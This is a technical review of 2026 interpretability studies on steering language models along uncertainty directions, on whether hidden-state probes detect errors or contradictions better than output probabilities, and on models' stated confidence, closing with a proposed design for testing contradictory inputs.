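| Conflicting evidence | contradictory, inconsistent, conflicting | conclusive, substantiated |
| General uncertainty | doubtful, dubious, uncertain | unequivocally, decisively |

With the Jacobian lens's matrix J(ℓ), which links layer ℓ to the final layer, the method then works out which change to a hidden state would raise each word's logit:

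g(word) = J(ℓ)ᵀ·diag(γ)·u(word)

Here u(word) is the word's row in the unembedding matrix, and γ holds the final normalisation's scaling factor for each entry. For each category, the method averages the directions of the doubt words and subtracts the average for the certainty words. It then makes the four resulting directions orthogonal to one another.

Braun and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-27B along one of four directions at a time, either while the model read the question or during 50 tokens of its reasoning. They report that steering can make the model hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions, and that the ambiguity direction did this partway through its reasoning. Their evidence is individual answers at increasing steering strengths. Without accuracy, entropy or counts over many questions, it can't show whether the four directions have reliably different effects, or whether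 any of them spreads probability over competing answers.

The test is also partly circular. The conflict direction is constructed to make words like "contradictory" more probable and words like "conclusive" less so. If a steered model starts to write hesitantly, this confirms that the construction works, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same direction when it reads two incompatible statements.

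In a separate test that comes closer to that question, Braun and colleagues wrote 12 matched pairs of prompts for each category. In one pair, a ledger gives an account's opening balance as £4,200, and an equally authoritative statement gives £3,900 in the contradictory prompt and £4,200 in the consistent one. They averaged the differences in hidden states between contradictory and consistent prompts and used the Jacobian lens to find the words closest to the result. "Controversial" and "contentious" were among the top four of about 248,000 vocabulary entries, and phrases meaning "must avoid" and "cannot" also ranked high. Random directions gave no meaningful words.

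Qwen's hidden states therefore seem to encode this kind of contradiction in a form related to words for conflict. However, the directions that the matched prompts gave for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflict have cosine similarities between 0.51 and 0.65, so all three share a large component. The consistent ledger prompt also repeats a number, while the contradictory one doesn't, so part of the difference may reflect repetition.

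Researchers could use these prompts for a causal test by adding the difference, unscaled, to the consistent ledger prompt and checking whether the model becomes less certain of a calculation based on £4,200. Braun and colleagues instead steered with the directions built from words.

They also use the four directions to predict wrong answers by multiplying a score for the hidden state at the end of the reasoning by the average output entropy. The table shows the AUROC of this product and of its two parts across four benchmarks, comparing only answers of similar length.

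| Model | Output entropy | U-Space score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.689 | 0.667 | 0.710 |
| Magistral Small | 0.626 | 0.676 | 0.683 |

The product beats output entropy in all three models, so the directions contain some information about errors that average entropy misses. The benchmarks test general knowledge, science and mathematics rather than contradictory input.

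### How large the pushes were

The results apply to ordinary text only if the pushes were close to natural size, and the experiments differ widely in this respect.

| Experiment | Size of each push | Where the researchers added it |
|---|---|---|
| G. and Lindsey, entropy | 1.5 times the difference between averages | Layers 4–20 of 80 |
| G. and Lindsey, surprise | 0.5 times the difference between averages | Layers 0–39 of 80 |
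| Kumaran and colleagues | 1.5–6% of the hidden state's length | One layer at a time |
| Pramono and colleagues, Qwen | Length of up to 10 | Layer 20, at every token |
| Braun and colleagues | 3–17% of the hidden state's length | Layers 32–54 of 64 |

Pushes at successive layers can add up, and Braun and colleagues steered 23 layers. If the direction were the same at every layer and nothing cancelled, a push of 9% per layer would add about twice the hidden state's original length. Hesitant answers after such a change could reflect general damage to the network as much as doubt. General damage is a less likely explanation in Gemma, where the push was far smaller, at most 6% at one layer. But scaling the vector to a fixed percentage removes its natural size, so even this push may be larger than the difference between the hidden states for a question that is easy for Gemma and one that is hard.

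Steering could also add up across layers in G. and Lindsey's surprise test, where half the natural difference at each of 40 layers would total 20 times that difference. The effective push seems to have been smaller, because output entropy changed about as much as it did across the surprise bins, not many times more. Surprising tokens also raised the entropy of the next prediction without any steering. Surprise therefore probably affects Llama's confidence in ordinary use, but the size of that effect is less certain.

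## Do internal probes know more than the output probabilities?

A probe that detects contradictions more accurately than a model's written answers is little evidence by itself that the model has internal information missing from its output probabilities. A yes-or-no answer shows only which option was more probable, not by how much. For example, if the model answers Yes for both a consistent leaflet and a contradictory one, but with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.73, the probabilities distinguish the two without a probe.

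The margin is a linear probe on the final, normalised hidden state, with the difference between the unembedding rows for Yes and No as its weights. A trained probe's weights are fitted to labelled examples, and the researcher can choose the layer where the probe works best. A trained probe should therefore often do somewhat better than the margin, even if the later layers lose no information.

The full set of logits contains more information than the margin or the entropy. There are usually many more logits than dimensions in the final hidden state, so a classifier trained on all the logits could recover almost anything a linear probe finds there, except along the few directions that the unembedding nearly ignores. A signal that reaches the last layer may therefore be missing from the margin or the entropy, but it is unlikely to be missing from the full logits. Anyone reporting that a signal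 was lost needs to specify which output measure they used.

### Answer, margin and probe on the same items

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compares all three. Models read a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, then answered YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change, such as a negation. In a separate maze task, models judged a statement about an ant's final position after a series of moves on a grid. The paper tests the logic probes on proof structures that were not in their training data. The AUROCs measure how well the margin and the probe separate true candidates from false ones.

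| Task and model | Written answers correct | Margin, AUROC | Probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% (always YES) | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Logic, Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Logic, Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Maze, 2–3 moves, Qwen3-0.6B | Always YES | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Maze, 4–6 moves, Qwen3-0.6B | Always YES | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the logic task, the smallest model's margins are all positive, so it always answers YES. Its answers therefore don't help distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones, but its margins contain most of the information the probe finds. The average margin is 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the threshold between NO and YES from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy to 81.0% on proof structures not used to fit the threshold. With the new threshold, a conclusion with a margin of 3.4 counts as valid and one with a margin of 2.4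 as invalid, although the model gives them YES probabilities of 0.97 and 0.92. Including four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, bringing the average margin to almost exactly zero and accuracy to 81.4% while largely preserving the ranking of the conclusions.

Written answers can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's verdict. The 8B model did worse than the 4B model because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Applying a fitted threshold to its margin gave 94.2% accuracy. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and order of options, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. With the letters A and B instead of meaningful answer words, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one order of options, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round and no threshold could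 have recovered the information it contained.

In the two larger models, the probe outperforms the margin by only about 0.01, and the confidence intervals barely exclude zero. In the smallest model, the lead is 0.077. Part of that lead may come from the probe's training on labelled examples, which the margin doesn't use.

### The control that reads only the candidate

A probe can also succeed on the logic task without checking any logic, because a negated sentence often sounds less plausible than the original. To measure this, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained a probe on the candidate conclusion alone. It reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the matching probe with premises, so about two thirds of the advantage over guessing did not require the premises. The share depends on the type of change. The candidate-only probe scored 0.933 on negations. When two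 words had swapped roles, it scored only 0.592, compared with 0.915 for the probe with premises.

The maze removes this shortcut by design. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so true and false candidates have exactly the same distribution. A probe given only the candidate scored 0.500.

On the longer paths, both margin and probe are close to chance. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the model had computed no verdict for a probe to recover, though a linear probe could also miss a verdict that isn't linearly encoded. On the shorter paths, the probe clearly outperforms the margin. Measured as distance from 0.5, the margin's score is 83% of the probe's on the logic task with this model, but only 43% on the short mazes. The probe therefore adds most on the mazes, which are the best-controlled task. This weakens the study's general claim that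 the gap is narrow, at least for problems a model can only partly solve. In Qwen3-1.7B, a slightly larger model, the maze margin alone reached 0.799, so the verdict does reach the output there.

When models wrote the conclusion themselves, simple features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. Villuri and colleagues computed ten such features, including length, format and whether the answer looked complete. With correctness labels based on keywords, the text features had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probes 0.856. When two language models judged the answers instead, the text features scored 0.947 for the 4B model and the probes 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which can be detected without access to the hidden states. The keyword labels also depended on the wording of the answer, so a probe could predict them by detecting wording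 rather than correctness.

### How much of the lead other controls remove

Several other studies from 2026 compare probes with predictors that don't use hidden states. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked three small models 784 factual questions and probed the hidden state just before the answer. The comparison classifiers used the question's wording, length, subject and, for some targets, expected difficulty.

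*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested a probe on logic puzzles, using a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times per token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in responses that had not yet stated an answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on long mathematical reasoning by Qwen3 models. It compared them with a classifier that used 11 features of the reasoning text, including the number and length of its sentences.

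| Control | Study and target | Probe's lead without the control | Probe's lead with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the prompt | Kazei, Qwen3-1.7B: whether a question concerns events after the model's training data ends | 36.0 points of accuracy over always choosing the commoner class | 3.0 points |
| Difficulty of the question | Kirin: whether the answer will be right | 0.153 in AUROC over token probabilities | 0.053 |
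| Length and other features of the response | Subhnil and colleagues, Qwen3-8B: whether the answer is right | 0.31 in AUROC over guessing | 0.04 |

Kazei's large drop occurred because nearly every question about a recent event names a year. In predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B's answer would be correct, the probe was only 2.4 points more accurate than the best prompt-based classifier, a difference within the noise. Its lead was 7.4 points in predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer.

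These results do not carry over to every model. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the correctness probe outperformed features of the prompt by 24.9 points in Llama 3.2 3B but by only 4.4 in Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 in the larger Qwen3-4B. Kazei suspects that training explains the difference between models, since Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Because the comparison is with prompt features, it doesn't show that the probe outperforms Llama's output probabilities.

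Kirin's remaining 0.053 has a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The size of the drop is also uncertain because the two analyses used different methods to combine hidden states with other predictors.

Comparing two answers to the same question controls for difficulty. Kirin took 73 pairs in which the model had answered the same puzzle once correctly and once incorrectly. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of pairs, compared with 52% for token probabilities and question features, so it detects more than difficulty. However, a basic classifier that counted words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens scored 75%, so the visible text was just as informative.

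Both may have detected how early an answer came in the response rather than whether it was right. In most pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in its response than the right one. On a larger set of pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer came first and 52% otherwise. On school arithmetic problems, where timing hardly differed, it was right on 53% of pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

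Subhnil and colleagues looked for the step at which a line of reasoning could no longer be rescued, by restarting the model from many points and checking whether any attempt still reached the right answer. These steps tend to come late, so a simple rule can predict where they occur from the length of the reasoning alone. In the 4B model, a probe trained to find the step did worse than this rule in all 10 runs.

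Their results also show how much a probe's score can depend on its training. In 76% of comparisons, one probe gave a higher score to reasoning with a fatal step than to reasoning the model could still have rescued. Another probe, trained differently on the same layers, did so in only 40%.

### Confidence that the model states

A model's stated confidence is a third readout, and it may measure something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer a question and rate their confidence. The models later saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". They rated their confidence before being told about this choice.

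In four models that answered without written reasoning, confidence stated in words predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, with a median AUROC difference of 0.13 across eight tests. The median difference for the answer token's probability was 0.02. Stated confidence showed a similar pattern in four reasoning models.

This difference alone does not show that stated confidence is a poor estimate of correctness. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in half of its answers and 60% in the rest, is right at exactly those rates, and commits only to the answers with 80% confidence. Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated but predicts commitment with an AUROC of 1 and correctness with an AUROC of only 0.62.

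Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran argues that measurement error alone would predict neither, but this holds only if the error doesn't affect the later decision. If a model overrates an answer when asked for its confidence and overrates it again when deciding whether to commit, the error will predict commitment without predicting correctness. The result shows that stated confidence contains something that affects behaviour but is unrelated to correctness. It could be a separate readiness to commit or a persistent mistake about the evidence.

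Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's hidden state immediately after its answer. They predicted the later commitment with an AUROC of up to 0.94 and correctness with 0.66, and their weight vectors were nearly orthogonal. The commitment probe's AUROC was about 0.12 higher than that of a combination of token probability and two forms of stated confidence. The correctness probe did no better than the same combination, so here it detected no information about correctness in the hidden state beyond those three measures.

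Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, also found different directions for accuracy and stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the weight vectors of probes for the two had a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. But the probes came from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence rating, which could itself make the directions differ. Directions built from average differences between hidden states were less clearly separate. Their similarity was as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one reply.

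Steering along the confidence direction changed Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from as low as 23% to as high as 99%, although the strongest steering vectors were three quarters as long as the average hidden state. Miao and Ungar then used a probe to estimate the model's accuracy and steered the stated confidence to match. They report calibration four to seven times better, but because the improvement relies on an outside probe, it doesn't show that the model can use its own accuracy signal when it states a number.

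Training can improve that step. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model with 2p − p² for a right answer with stated confidence p, and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability a, the average reward is:

a·(2p − p²) − (1 − a)·p² = 2ap − p²

The model gains most when p, its stated chance of being right, equals a, its actual chance. The expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

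The trained model did more than lower its stated confidence on every answer. A model that always stated 0.358 would also be well calibrated, but its average squared difference between confidence and outcome would be 0.230, compared with 0.166 for the trained model. Guo and colleagues found that the stated digit changed mainly in the late layers, and concluded that training improved how the model expressed a signal it already had. The reward applied to the whole response, so training may also have strengthened the signal itself.

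### A forecast that forms before the reasoning

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict real events from news articles in its prompt. Probes at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, predicted with an AUROC of about 0.76 whether the final forecast would be right.

The probe the researchers chose, which reads the hidden states late in the reasoning, separated right from wrong forecasts no better than the confidence the model stated after reasoning (0.756 compared with 0.758). Its estimates were better calibrated, with an error of 0.044 compared with 0.093.

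Features of the prompt may explain part of the early signal. The model answered correctly about 90% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and about 30% of the time when they did not. With an overall accuracy of 37%, predicting whether the model is right only from whether the correct answer appears in the articles would give an AUROC of about 0.63, which accounts for half of the probe's advantage over guessing. A probe can't determine which answer is correct, but it may detect that the articles point strongly to a single answer.

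The output also contains much of the forecast before any reasoning. When the researchers forced the larger 32B version to answer at once, its answer on 67% of questions matched the one it gave most often after reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. They could read the distribution of these immediate answers from the logits in a single pass. A fair test of an early probe should compare it with this kind of distribution.

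The probe has a clearer lead over output probabilities in mathematics. Sarfati and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on competition problems. Token probabilities over the whole response had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.894 for a probe that read the hidden state just before the final answer. After training that taught the model to state its confidence, the AUROCs rose to 0.865 and 0.929, and the probe's lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.06. Some of the lead may come from the labelled problems used to train the probe.

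The study came closest to testing conflicting evidence when it added a misleading article to the prompt. On 81% of 489 questions, the model adopted the article's claim and cited it openly. Across these prompts and others with one real article removed, the probe's output and the stated probability moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. This suggests that changes in the evidence usually affect both, but it does not suggest that disagreement between articles lowers either one.

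### What a test with contradictory input must hold fixed

In Villuri and colleagues' audit, the question is about the same property that the probe detects, so it is fair to compare the probe with the signed margin. In the museum leaflet example, however, the user asks about Mondays, while a conflict probe detects contradictions. If contradictory leaflets produce margins of 1 and −1 and consistent ones produce 5 and −5, the signed margin separates the two groups no better than guessing, but its absolute value separates them perfectly. The output measures should therefore include entropy and the absolute value of the margin.

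Before a test can claim that a conflict signal failed to reach these measures, it has to hold several things fixed:

- **The individual statements.** The researcher should combine two opening lines ("open" and "closed" on Mondays) with two versions of the small print, which gives two contradictory and two consistent leaflets. Each statement then occurs equally often in both groups, so a classifier that reads only one of them can do no better than guessing.
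- **Length and repetition.** The four leaflets should have the same length and format, with the small print worded differently from the opening line so that the consistent ones don't repeat themselves.
- **The question and the answer.** Both groups need the same question, which fixes its difficulty and the relevant stored knowledge. The comparison should also pair leaflets to which the model gives the same answer, or the probe may detect only the answer.
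- **The run and the token.** The hidden state and the output probabilities should come from the same token in the same run. A confidence rating from a later prompt, or an answer after further reasoning, adds computation of its own.
- **The training data and the scoring.** A classifier on the output measures should learn from the same labelled leaflets as the probe and face the same test leaflets. The researcher should choose the probe's layer on separate data and compare AUROCs, so that a badly placed threshold doesn't count as a lost signal.

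If the probe is still clearly more accurate than the output probabilities, the researcher can train another probe on the final hidden state. If that one succeeds, it would mean that the signal is still present in the last layer but hardly affects the answer's probability. If it fails but a probe trained on a middle layer succeeds, the signal has faded or changed form before the output.
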